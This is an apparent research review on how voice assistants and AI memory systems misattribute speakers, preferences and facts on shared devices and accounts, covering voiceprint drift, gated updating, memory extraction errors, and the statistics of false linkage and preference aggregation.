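A language model that takes audio directly could try to recognise speakers without a separate encoder. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a model using an encoder as a tool answered 97% of a benchmark's speaker-retrieval questions correctly. The best model it listed without an encoder, Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, got 69% right. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

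### What changes when each speaker has a memory

Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *AFA*, built an assistant that identifies the speaker and then opens that person's profile and chat history. They tested it with 15 pairs of invented users with different personalities, alternating each pair's questions as if two people were taking turns at one device. Each user asked ten questions, for a total of 300.

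They scored the answers by *persona attribution accuracy*, which measures whether an answer leans towards the right user's profile or the other user's. Some questions lean towards one profile anyway, as a cooking question does towards a chef's, so the metric subtracts the similarity of a reference answer:

lift(*y*, *p*) = sim(*y*, *p*) − sim(*y*₀, *p*).

Here *y* is the assistant's answer, *y*₀ is the reference answer, *p* is a profile, and sim is now the similarity between text embeddings. An answer counts as correct if its lift is greater for the right user's profile than for the wrong user's.

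With one mixed history and no profiles, 35.7% of answers were correct. This rose to 60.3% when each user had a separate history and a fixed profile, and to 61.3% when the assistant updated the profiles after each question. Two people rated 50 of the answers for how well they suited the user, without knowing which system had written them. They gave the personalised answers 3.7 out of 5 and the others 2.3.

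Nearly four in ten answers still failed in the 300-question test. Errors in speaker recognition can't explain these failures, because the test assumed that the recogniser had picked the right person every time. The failures arose later, when the language model wrote the answer or when the metric judged it. The recogniser made no mistakes in its own test, but that test used only five synthetic voices and 50 clips, and a perfect score on 50 clips is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

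The metric probably accounts for many of them. The reference answers were written for the right user, which puts generic answers at a disadvantage. Suppose Mara asks for weekend ideas, and the reference answer has a similarity of 0.50 to her profile and 0.30 to Jonas's. A generic answer might score 0.40 and 0.30. Its lift is −0.10 for Mara and 0 for Jonas, so the metric attributes it to Jonas, although it contains nothing about him and is closer to Mara's profile.

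Al-Ratrout and colleagues interpret the 35.7% as drift towards the wrong user, since it is below the 50% expected from guessing. Some answers did drift. In one case, a rock fan asked about clothes and the assistant mentioned pastel hair colours, which came from the other user's chat about Easter. But generic answers would also push the score below 50%, so neither 35.7% nor the remaining 38.7% is a rate of contamination.

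They also credit nearly all of the improvement to identifying the speaker. But the version without speaker identification also had no profiles, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. When the assistant had to build each profile from conversation alone, it reached only 41% after 20 turns. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from already having a good profile, which an assistant in a real home may not have at first.

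### How a voice drifts away from its voiceprint

People's voices change with age, illness and tiredness, and recordings change with the room and the microphone. Zhang and colleagues measured the combined effect on recordings of 373 people made over 90 days, and followed up 118 of them about a year later. They stored each person's first recording and set a threshold of 0.475, which let through about 2% of other people's voices. They then kept both fixed.

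| Time since the first recording | Right speaker rejected | Wrong speaker accepted | Average similarity for the right speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 days | 29.8% | 2.0% | 0.538 |
| 60–100 days | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.495 |
| 365–450 days | 55.6% | 1.4% | 0.446 |

As a user's voice drifts from a fixed voiceprint, the assistant misses more links to that user's profile but doesn't make more false ones. If it opened a new profile every time it found no match, it would scatter a regular user's information over more and more profiles.

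The rejection rate is high even on the first day, partly because a single recording has to represent the person in every room and mood. A newer encoder did much better, but it still rejected 5.2% of genuine samples within a day and 13.0%, or about one in eight, after a year.

Ageing does not account for all of this. Among recordings made in bedrooms or dormitories, with normal noise and the speaker feeling normal, rejections rose from 16.4% in the first day to 29.7% after 60–100 days. The one-year recordings lack complete notes on these conditions, so the effect of changes in the voice cannot be separated from that of the setting.

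### Letting the voiceprint follow the voice

The obvious remedy is to update the voiceprint as the person keeps talking, but a mistaken match will then alter the voiceprint too. If the assistant mistakes Jonas for Mara once and blends his voice into her voiceprint, his next request will match it a little better, and the one after that better still.

EvoSpeakerMem, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, uses two thresholds to limit this. It links a request to the closest known voice if the similarity is at least 0.489, and otherwise starts a new profile. It changes the stored voiceprint only if the similarity is at least 0.58. A request that scores 0.52 therefore adds its content to Mara's memory but leaves her voiceprint alone. When a request does pass the second threshold, the new voiceprint is

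*c* ← (*nc* + *e*) / (*n* + 1),

where *c* is the old voiceprint, *e* is the new embedding and *n* is the number of requests linked to the person so far. After nine requests, the tenth has a weight of one tenth. Since *n* also counts requests that were too uncertain to change the voiceprint, the voiceprint becomes harder to move over time. This limits the damage from a mistake but also slows the response to a real change in the voice.

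The researchers compared this *gated updating* with three simpler policies. One keeps only the first sample, one updates the voiceprint after every link, and one stores every linked sample and averages the five most similar. They tested the policies on ten long written conversations between pairs of people, which software read aloud in three different sets of synthetic voices. They turned questions such as "What did Caroline research?" into "What did I research?", so the assistant had to recognise the voice to know whose memory to search.

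The test had 60 speakers and 4,113 questions. In one version, the researchers altered the recorded conversations, but not the questions, to imitate different rooms, microphones and background noise. An answer counted as correct only if the assistant also opened the right person's memory.

| Policy, with altered recordings | Profiles created for 60 speakers | Questions answered correctly | Wrong memory opened | No memory opened |
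|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first sample | 410 | 60.2% | 1 | 33 |
| Update after every link | 216 | 70.2% | 115 | 5 |
| Gated updating | 224 | 71.8% | 0 | 4 |
| Keep every sample | 154 | 72.4% | 116 | 4 |

Under the first policy, the assistant almost always opened a memory that belonged to the right person, but fragmentation often left that memory incomplete. When the assistant could search everyone's memories at once under the same policy, it answered 69.3% of the questions.

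Keeping every sample created the fewest profiles and gave the most correct answers. Compared with gated updating, it answered about 26 more questions correctly but opened a stranger's memory 116 more times. Choosing between them by answer accuracy alone would therefore favour the method that exposes people's information. This trade-off disappeared with clean recordings, where gated updating answered more questions correctly (75.3% against 73.6%) and again never opened the wrong memory.

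The 116 errors, 2.8% of the questions, were probably not spread evenly across speakers. Under every policy, the software linked two of the 60 speakers to somebody else's profile the first time they spoke. Each speaker asked about 69 questions on average, so one or two people whose voiceprints had merged with another person's could account for all the errors. In that case, the assistant would have failed them nearly every time. Gated updating probably recovered from the two early mistakes because the matches were too weak to change the voiceprints, so the newcomers soon got their own profiles.

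### How far to trust the zero

The count of zero depends on the second threshold. On clean recordings, gated updating opened the wrong memory 115 times at a threshold of 0.50 and 32 times at 0.54. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.58 after seeing these results, so the clean test isn't independent evidence for that value. The altered recordings are a better check, but they use the same synthetic voices.

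Even when the assistant opens the right memory, some of what's in it may be wrong. With the altered recordings, about 0.3% of the links made under gated updating were wrong, or nearly 60 spoken turns. What was said in those turns went into someone else's memory, and EvoSpeakerMem can't remove it later. The assistant uses the first threshold to decide what to write down, and that threshold is looser than the second, which protects the voiceprint.

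A harder test interleaved each conversation with a parallel one between two more speakers, who had the same names but contradictory facts. With gated updating, the system again opened no wrong memories in 1,371 questions. When it kept every sample, it opened 33.

The result was worse when the researchers added *diarization*, software that divides a session into groups of turns by speaker. EvoSpeakerMem then matched each group, rather than each turn, to a known voice. In the four-speaker test, gated updating now opened the wrong memory 32 times, about as often as the other policies. In the two-speaker tests it did so 272 times with clean recordings and 320 times with altered ones, out of 4,113. If diarization puts Jonas's turns in the same group as Mara's, they all go to one profile, and a careful rule for updating voiceprints can't separate them afterwards. This weakness matters because an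 assistant listening to a family dinner would need some way to divide up the conversation.

The researchers didn't test gated updating on the recordings of the 373 people, so it is also unclear how well it would work with real voices. They tested the other approaches on streams that mixed two to four of those speakers. Keeping every sample instead of only the first raised the B-cubed F1 score from 46.8% to 65.3%, but lowered the share of links that were correct from 66.3% to 52.6%. The trade-off between fragmentation and contamination is therefore much worse with real recordings than with synthetic speech.

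The thresholds would need adjusting too. In the real recordings, even samples from the first day had an average similarity of only 0.538 to the speaker's first recording, so many genuine requests would have fallen below the 0.58 needed to update the voiceprint. After a year, the average genuine sample also fell below the linking threshold, so the assistant might not recognise a student who came home after a year abroad.

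### Relatives, children and short requests

Recognising a voice at home is easier than searching a database of millions because there are few voices to choose from, but those voices are often alike. Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, compared recordings of public figures and their relatives. For the best encoder they tested, the equal error rate was 5.3% when the wrong speaker was unrelated and 9.8% when the wrong speaker was a relative. Two sisters or two brothers were easier to confuse than a brother and a sister.

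The overall error rate was 5.4%, but this obscures the difficulty of telling relatives apart, because only 3.4% of the wrong-speaker comparisons involved relatives. In a house with two teenage sisters, such comparisons happen every day. Identical twins are even harder to tell apart. *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019) describes an earlier test with short utterances in which the error rate was 2.8% for all speakers and 10.5% for twins.

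One way to tell similar voices apart is to look for what distinguishes the members of a particular household. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets*, did this at Amazon by training a small additional model for each home. These models cut the equal error rate by 45–71% in simulated homes with two to seven similar voices, and by 49% on Amazon's real-world data.

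*Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) stresses that a model that recognises household members by voice must also reject people who don't live in the home. If each comparison wrongly accepts 2% of strangers and the comparisons are independent, a guest in a home with four known voices has about an 8% chance of matching at least one of them. The chance is probably higher if the guest is a close relative of a resident, such as a sister, because their voices may be similar.

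Children are hard to recognise by voice because their voices change quickly and researchers have fewer recordings of them. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard system had an equal error rate of 13.2% for kindergarten children and 4.4% for tenth-graders. The researchers also followed eight children from first to fourth grade. The error rate was 23–40% for recordings made one to three years apart, against 16–23% for recordings from the same year. The paper's best method reduced the average error rate for a one-year gap from about 31% to 25%. Eight children are too few for precise figures, but a family would be wise to record a child's voice again every year.

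Requests to a smart speaker are short, often only a second or two. In the synthetic test of EvoSpeakerMem with altered recordings, gated updating correctly assigned 99.1% of turns that lasted at least two seconds, but only 77.4% of turns that lasted one to two seconds. Only 252 turns were that short, but short requests such as "play some jazz" are more typical than the long turns that made up most of the test.

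Figures on how well systems recognise speakers with different accents are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues gave their synthetic voices different English accents but didn't report results for each accent. Their overall scores could therefore hide a group of speakers whom the system often confuses.

### What home speakers do with a voice they don't know

Google's speakers, which now run Gemini for Home, recognise people with a feature called Voice Match. Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* explains that with Voice Match on, the assistant won't share someone's emails or calendar entries unless it recognises that person's voice. If the household turns Voice Match off and then switches personal results back on, anyone can hear those results.

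If a Google speaker doesn't recognise a guest's voice, it won't read out the owner's calendar, but Google may still store the guest's questions in the owner's account. If Google later uses those questions to personalise answers, the assistant could treat the guest's interest in fishing as the owner's. Mistaking the guest's voice for the owner's is worse, because the speaker may then also read out the owner's information.

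Music and video work similarly. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, a guest who asks for a YouTube video gets it from the account of the first person who set up Voice Match. In a family, that person is likely to be the parent who set up the speaker.

Guest Mode avoids most of this. While it is on, Google automatically deletes the voice activity from the owner's account and the assistant gives no personal results. But someone has to remember to turn it on, and anyone in the room can turn it off by asking.

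How an assistant treats unknown voices matters most for children. Under the "allow all responses" setting described in Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses*, only children whom Voice Match recognises get filtered answers about violent or explicit topics, while others get the same answers as adult guests. Given the error rates for young children, "filter responses for guests" is the safer choice, because the filter stays on when Voice Match fails to recognise a child.

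For Alexa's voice ID, Amazon updates each person's voice model over time, which should help with drift, and deletes it if Alexa hasn't recognised the voice for 18 months. Amazon's FAQ doesn't explain how confident Alexa must be before a recording can change the model, a choice that strongly affected the results in the tests of EvoSpeakerMem.

Even when Alexa recognises a speaker, the apps that run on it, which Amazon calls skills, don't automatically do the same. According to Amazon's *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill*, a skill by default treats everyone on an account as the same user. A recipe skill could therefore mix Mara's and Jonas's tastes even if Alexa had recognised both of them.

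Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon warns that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for another request. Alexa may also group related requests made in short succession into one chat. If Mara asks about hotels in Paris and Jonas adds that he can't manage stairs, the assistant has to check the voice again when Jonas speaks, or it will attribute his difficulty with stairs to Mara.

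Households can set Alexa to ask for a spoken confirmation code before a purchase, but anyone nearby can hear the code.

Giving every unknown voice its own profile, as EvoSpeakerMem does, would keep guests' questions out of the owner's history, but it would also mean storing voiceprints of visitors who may never have agreed. Zhang and colleagues warn that such records could be used for surveillance. For a dinner guest, answering the question and storing nothing would avoid both problems.

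## Things a user says or buys on someone else's behalf

Even if the kitchen speaker always recognises Mara's voice and nobody else uses her accounts, her user model can still fill up with other people's details, because she buys presents and asks questions for her family.

Google acknowledged this problem in January 2026, when it released a test version of Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists mistaking another person's preferences for the user's own among the feature's known faults. In its example, someone buys heavy metal concert tickets as a birthday present for a brother. Gemini infers from the emailed receipt that the buyer likes heavy metal and suggests concerts nearby. Shared household accounts can lead to the same mistake, but in this case only one person uses the account.

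The receipt accurately shows who paid and which band is playing, but receipts rarely show who will attend. Gemini would need other evidence, such as an email to the brother about his present. Google also warns in its list that Gemini may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned a day after buying it. A purchase is therefore fairly weak evidence of taste even when people shop for themselves. The list has no figures for how often these mistakes happen.

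### Gifts, clients and fictional characters

The table shows five things Mara might do from her own account, with a false and an accurate memory entry for each.

| What Mara does | False entry | Accurate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Buys heavy metal tickets for her brother | Likes heavy metal | Her brother probably likes heavy metal |
| Asks what cake to bake for her mother, who has diabetes | Has diabetes | Her mother has diabetes |
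| Pastes in a friend's email that begins "I'm leaving my husband" and asks how to reply | Is leaving her husband | A friend is leaving her husband |
| Writes a story narrated by a retired smuggler | Used to be a smuggler | Is writing a story about a smuggler |
| Drafts bankruptcy papers for a client | Is bankrupt | Works on bankruptcy cases |

The question about the cake is the easiest to attribute correctly because Mara mentions her mother, and the assistant only has to retain that detail. An order for concert tickets may not indicate that they are for someone else. In the pasted email and the story, "I" refers to someone other than Mara, so a rule that attributes every "I" to the account holder will fail.

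More evidence usually makes an inference safer, but work for clients is an exception. If Mara drafts forty bankruptcy applications a year for clients, each one makes the false entry about her own finances look better supported. Keeping each client's work in a separate project would help.

Two of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied seem to come from invented worlds. One user had written about ending a senate's power to dissolve the house "in this model", apparently a simulated political system. ChatGPT stored this with the words "in their model", so the entry doesn't appear to describe a real constitutional reform. Another user asked for a more interesting occupation for what seems to be a fictional character. ChatGPT recorded the new job, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, under the character's name. This avoids confusing the character with the user, but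 the entry doesn't show that the character is fictional.

### How often people ask for others

The best counts of how often users ask on someone else's behalf come from health questions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Depending on the country, 46–64% were about the user's own health. The rest were about a dependant or another person, or didn't make clear whose health they concerned. Many of the unclear ones were probably general questions, such as how a vaccine works.

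Questions about dependants were uncommon, but they made up a larger share of women's health conversations than men's in Nigeria (11% compared with 1%), Pakistan (9% and 4%) and Brazil (6% and 1%). In India, the share was 3% for both. An assistant that assumed every condition belonged to the account holder would therefore wrongly attribute illnesses to women more often than to men in those three countries. The participants were paid volunteers from one crowdsourcing platform, so the gap could differ among ChatGPT users generally.

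Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which about one in seven personal health questions concerned someone other than the user.

Misidentifying the person can make medical advice worse. Fasting, for example, is safe for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. In one study, a language model rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers twice, first without and then with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. With the profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13–17 percentage points.

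This is a good argument for letting an assistant use someone's medical history, as long as the history belongs to the person who will follow the advice. If Mara's user model contains her mother's diabetes, the assistant may warn Mara against a fast that would do her no harm. If Mara asks whether her mother could fast and the assistant considers only Mara's conditions, it may miss a real danger. The researchers' profiles could contain similar mistakes, because software extracted them from whatever the users had typed. Any illness the software wrongly assigned to a user could have inflated the increase in high-risk ratings.

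### How "my mother" drops out

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) divides building a user model into two steps. Software first extracts facts the user stated, then infers further attributes from them.

Suppose Mara writes, "My mother's diabetes makes birthdays tricky. What cake could I bake?" A language model first has to compress this into a short entry. "Mother has diabetes" would be fine, but the shorter "Has diabetes" would be misleading, because the memory describes Mara and any entry without a subject reads as a fact about her.

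Software can still make a mistake at the second step after completing the first correctly. If Mara's record contains "mother has diabetes" and a series of questions about sugar-free baking, the software might infer that Mara avoids sugar. The record is complete, but the software has treated her mother's diet as Mara's.

The extraction prompt in *Belief Memory* (2026) asks for a separate "subject" field in every entry, alongside fields for what the memory states about that subject. Mara's message would become something like "Mara's mother", "has", "diabetes". The subject field can serve as an owner label, and a program can easily check that it isn't empty, but the language model can still enter the wrong person.

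*MemBubble* (2026) uses a more restrictive prompt, which excludes one-off tasks, such as writing a cover letter, and facts about third parties that reveal nothing about the user. That would keep most of Mara's bankruptcy cases out of the assistant's memory of her. It might also exclude her mother's diabetes, which Mara would probably like the assistant to remember next year. The prompt requires a word-for-word quote from the user to support each entry, but this doesn't guarantee that the entry is about the right person. The quote "diabetes makes birthdays tricky" could support an entry about Mara or her mother.

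Quoted conversations also cause confusion. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is it my preference?* that three memory systems stored 76–99% of the preferences in deliberately misleading material under the wrong user.

### What the ChatGPT memories can show

The finding by Dash and colleagues that 84% of ChatGPT's memory was grounded in users' own text is less reassuring than it sounds, because it comes from a count of matching words. On average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memory entries. The average was 47% when the researchers compared entries only with the message that triggered them.

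This measure barely changes when an entry attributes a fact to the wrong person. If Mara writes "My mother has diabetes", the false entry "User has diabetes" shares two of its three words with her message. The correct entry, "User's mother has diabetes", shares three of its four. Once an earlier entry contains the word "user", every word of the false entry has a match, so the entry scores 100%.

The researchers also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. This is a better test because a careful judge would notice that the entry left out the mother.

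| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The bottom two rows add up to 9%, or about 185 of the 2,050 entries, but this isn't the share of entries about the wrong person. GPT-4o rated some entries low because it couldn't see files users had uploaded. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter about "my experience", and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o found no support for the name, which was probably in the file. If Mara uploaded Jonas's CV and used the same wording to get a letter for him, ChatGPT could save his name as hers.

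A conversation doesn't always show whom the user is asking for. After a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana, an entry GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. The entry is probably true, but it would be false if the user was making a playlist for a friend. The study's 80 participants could have settled such cases by marking which entries described them, but GPT-4o rated the entries instead, and two of the researchers checked a sample.

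### Confusing one named person with another

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests that trace a wrong answer to the part of a memory system that caused it. One test, with 100 short essays about invented people and 300 questions, comes close to the problem of losing track of whom a fact is about. One essay mentions that Yuki Tanaka avoids shellfish because it gives her hives. A direct question is what food to avoid serving her. A misleading question is whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish, and the correct answer is that the assistant has no information about him.

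Misleading questions made up 52.3% of the total, so a system that always said it knew nothing about anyone would get more than half right. The overall score therefore can't distinguish systems that mix people up from systems that forget them.

Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems, Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem, and traced the errors in this test mainly to forgetting. Three of the systems compressed the essays so much that details were lost, while Mem0 often failed to store the details in the first place. In most of the tests, using a stronger language model didn't make the memory systems more accurate. The error breakdown has no category for answers that used one person's facts for another, so it doesn't show how often a system wrongly attributed an allergy to Noah.

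The test also makes the subject easier to identify than it often is in ordinary use, because the essays and questions contain full names. Mara's ticket order contains only her own name. A good result would show that a system can keep named people apart, but not that it can detect when Mara is shopping for someone else.

Even a name may not be enough to identify the right person. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) tested a memory system on 1,200 unfinished messages, such as one about a meeting with "Alex". In 223 of them, the first name fitted more than one person in memory. For 145 of those, or 65%, the system gave the language model a fact about the wrong person. In 94 of the 145 cases, the right fact ranked first among those retrieved and the wrong one ranked lower. An assistant that retrieves several memories at once can therefore include the wrong person's details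 even when its first choice is correct.

To reduce these errors, the researchers gave each candidate a score:

score = *a* + *b* + 0.25 × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Here *a* is 1 if the user is writing to the candidate, and 0 otherwise. *b* is the share of the recipient's recorded connections that lead to the candidate. *t* is the time since the system last stored or confirmed a fact about the candidate, and *h* is the half-life of the last term. The system turns the scores into probabilities by doubling each one, taking the exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all candidates.

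Suppose Mara is writing to her colleague Ben about a meeting with Alex, and she knows both a colleague called Alex Chen and a cousin called Alex. If 40% of Ben's connections lead to Chen, and the latest fact about Chen is one halving period old, Chen scores 0.4 + 0.125 = 0.525. The cousin has no connection to Ben but came up a moment ago, and scores 0.25. Chen's probability is about 63%, so the system keeps the facts about Chen and drops the facts about the cousin.

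This method reduced confusion between people with the same first name in the researchers' own test data. It couldn't separate two speakers whom the memory recorded under the same name. It also depends on an accurate record of who is connected to whom, which is hard to build from email. Venkatachary warns that Gemini may mistake a mother for a grandmother, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left.

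A stricter filter would keep only facts about the person the user is writing to, but Deng and Sinchaisri point out that this can throw away useful facts about third parties. A personal assistant could similarly retrieve only facts about the user. That would suit a question about Mara's own diet, but when she asks for running shoes for Jonas, the assistant would miss that he has flat feet and might suggest shoes in her size.

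## What a wrong link does to inferred preferences, intent and values

An assistant also infers things that users never state. From months of bookings and questions, it may conclude that Mara travels cheaply, sleeps badly after coffee or wants to change jobs. If some of that data came from Jonas, these conclusions can be wrong even though the assistant recorded each booking and question accurately. The size of the error is often easy to calculate.

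### How false links weaken a pattern

Suppose an assistant compares Mara's coffee orders with the sleep her watch records. On average, she sleeps 0.50 hours less for each extra coffee. But on one day in five, the order the assistant linked to her was Jonas's. If his coffee is unrelated to her sleep, those days show no pattern, and the average difference over all days falls to about 0.40 hours per cup.

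Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues (2017), in *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty*, credit Neter and colleagues with first showing this effect, in a paper from 1965. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, write the slope as a weighted average:

slope = (1 − *f*) *s*₁ + *f* *s*₀.

Here *f* is the share of links that are false, *s*₁ is the slope among the correct links, and *s*₀ is the slope among the false ones. With *f* = 0.2, *s*₁ = 0.50 and *s*₀ = 0, the formula gives 0.40. It assumes that the coffee counts have the same average and spread in both groups.

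In a household, *s*₀ is often not zero. If Mara and Jonas usually go to the café together, his order roughly predicts hers, and the slope among the false links might be 0.25. The overall slope is then 0.45. If he drinks more on the days she drinks less, *s*₀ could be −0.25, and the overall slope 0.35. Robach and colleagues also expect some pattern among false links in real data, because the details software uses for matching, such as age, tend to be related to what the analyst is studying.

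When *s*₀ is zero, dividing the slope by 1 − *f* corrects it, but only if the analyst knows *f*, the share of links that are false. In the Italian household survey, 16% of links were false at the threshold Robach and colleagues chose. Adding invented people to the data gave an estimate of 10% for this share, and the program's match probabilities gave 2%. With 16% false links, a true slope of 0.50 would shrink to 0.42, and a correction based on the 2% estimate would raise it only to 0.43.

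### Whom missed links leave out

A stricter matching rule reduces the dilution but creates a different bias. In the same survey, Robach and colleagues compared the age at which people expected to retire in 2012 with the age they gave in 2014, using a region where 898 people had taken part in both years. With a loose rule, false links distorted the slope relating the two answers. With a very strict rule, nearly all the links were right, but the people who remained were unusual and the slope was wrong again. An intermediate threshold came closer to the correct slope but found only 26% of the true matches.

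A strict matching rule favours people with distinctive details because they are easier to match with confidence, as Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Record Linkage*. The same can happen with one person's messages. If half of Mara's questions are about her bankruptcy cases and half are about travel, the legal questions are easy to recognise as hers, but Jonas could have asked the travel ones. A cautious assistant that keeps 90% of the legal questions and 30% of the travel questions would build a profile of her that is 75% law. That profile would make her seem more focused on work than she is, even though every question in it is hers.

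### One profile for two people

Mara chooses budget travel nine times out of ten, and Jonas one time out of ten. If she makes 70% of the choices on their shared account, the share of budget choices is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The profile describes someone with a mild preference for budget travel. That is too weak for Mara and the wrong way round for Jonas.

An assistant that assigns choices to users by taste can exaggerate how much their tastes differ. Suppose Mara and Jonas make 100 travel choices between them. Mara makes 63 budget choices and 7 comfortable ones, and Jonas makes 3 budget choices and 27 comfortable ones. An assistant that credits every budget choice to Mara and every comfortable one to Jonas gets 90 of the 100 right, but Mara's profile then shows that she always travels cheaply, and Jonas's that he never does. *Causal Record Linkage* warns of a similar circularity,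 in which the matching favours pairs of records that fit the relationship under study.

Some systems learn from comparisons, such as which of two answers a user preferred, and these combine people in a less obvious way. The usual method gives each option a score *u* and assumes that the probability of someone choosing *a* over *b* is

*e*^*u*(*a*) / (*e*^*u*(*a*) + *e*^*u*(*b*)).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied choices that depend on *hidden context*, meaning information that the learning software doesn't get. On a shared account, that includes who is choosing. They proved that standard preference learning then ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison with another option.

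Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that the best-fitting scores rank options in the same order as the Borda count. With these scores, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every option any score.

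The table applies the rule to four places to stay, with Mara making 70% of the comparisons. The hostel wins every comparison she makes and none of Jonas's, so its count is 0.70. The guesthouse beats two of the other three options whoever is choosing, so its count is 0.67. The last column shows what happens if the system adds a second chain hotel that both of them like slightly less than the first.

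| Option | Mara's ranking | Jonas's ranking | Borda count | With a second chain hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostel | 1st | 4th | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Guesthouse | 2nd | 2nd | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Chain hotel | 3rd | 3rd | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Luxury hotel | 4th | 1st | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The guesthouse moves into first place, although neither Mara nor Jonas has changed their mind about it and the hostel still beats it in 70% of their direct comparisons. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies a particular problem for language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer. They also note that the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over divisive ones. That may suit Mara and Jonas when they travel together, but it is a poor guide to where Mara would stay alone.

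According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. The hostel would then win, and Jonas's choices would have no effect. An assistant that only keeps written notes about its user can still mix two people's tastes in those notes, even though it doesn't calculate Borda counts.

### Two stable people who look like one changeable person

An account with 66% budget choices could also belong to one person who has no firm view and picks budget travel about two times in three. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of one-off anonymous choices can distinguish these cases. A third possible explanation is that some of the choices came from people who didn't care but had to click something.

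Even if the assistant knew that two people shared the account equally, it couldn't work out how much their preferences differed. If one chooses budget travel 90% of the time and the other 10%, their combined choices split evenly, as they would at 70% and 30%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also constructs different pairs of user types that produce identical comparison data.

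Asking the same person twice would help. A single person who chose budget travel 66% of the time at random would give two different answers 2 × 0.66 × 0.34, or 45%, of the time. Mara would do so only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the time, and so would Jonas. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap measures how much people really differ:

*D*₁ − *D*₂ = *τ*/2.

*D*₁ is how often two answers differ when the system draws a new person for each answer, and *D*₂ is how often they differ when both come from the same person. *τ* is the variance between people's average answers, with budget counted as +1 and comfort as −1. For Mara and Jonas, *D*₁ − *D*₂ is 0.27 and *τ* is 0.54. If all the answers came from one changeable person, *D*₁ − *D*₂ and *τ* would both be zero.

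An assistant on a shared account can't easily do this, because it doesn't know which answers came from the same person. It could assume that one person makes all the choices in a single sitting. If those choices agreed with each other much more often than choices from different days, several people might be using the account. But Mara may travel cheaply with friends and comfortably for work, which would produce the same pattern. The test can find two stable ways of choosing without showing whether they belong to two people.

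An assistant that gives more weight to recent choices can also mistake a second user's choices for a change in the first user's preferences. Suppose it starts with a 0.90 chance that Mara wants budget travel and moves this estimate a fifth of the way towards each new choice. Jonas then picks four comfortable hotels in a row, which the assistant attributes to Mara. The estimate drops to 0.37, and the assistant may conclude that Mara no longer likes hostels. After she makes five budget choices, the estimate has risen only to 0.79.

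Preferences that switch back and forth hint at two users, because a person whose tastes have changed usually doesn't keep changing back. The history doesn't show this switching if Jonas starts using the account in October and soon does most of the travel planning. It then looks much like the history of one person who came into some money in the autumn.

### How much a message reveals about intent

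Mistakes about intent can matter more than mistakes about hotel preferences. If a message on Mara's account reads like a plan to hurt somebody, how strongly should it count as evidence that she has such a plan?

Let *h*₁ be the probability that Mara would write the message if she had the plan, and *h*₀ the probability that she would write it if she didn't, perhaps because she was angry or joking. If nobody else uses the account, the likelihood ratio is *h*₁/*h*₀. With *h*₁ = 0.2 and *h*₀ = 0.01, the message is 20 times as likely if she has the plan.

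Now let *q* be the chance that Mara is the one writing, judged before reading the message, and let *b* be the probability that the other user would write it. If Mara has the plan, the message can come from her, with probability *qh*₁, or from the other user, with probability (1 − *q*)*b*. If she doesn't, the first part becomes *qh*₀ and the second stays the same. The likelihood ratio is therefore

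LR = (*qh*₁ + (1 − *q*)*b*) / (*qh*₀ + (1 − *q*)*b*).

Suppose Jonas writes thrillers and tries out scenes on the assistant, so *b* is 0.2, and Mara does 60% of the writing. The ratio is then (0.12 + 0.08) / (0.006 + 0.08), or about 2.3. If one account holder in a thousand had such a plan, a ratio of 20 would raise the probability that Mara has one to about 2%, but a ratio of 2.3 raises it only to about 0.2%.

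| Chance that Mara is writing | Jonas writes thrillers (*b* = 0.2) | Jonas rarely writes such things (*b* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 95% | 10 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 60% | 2.3 to 1 | 12 to 1 |

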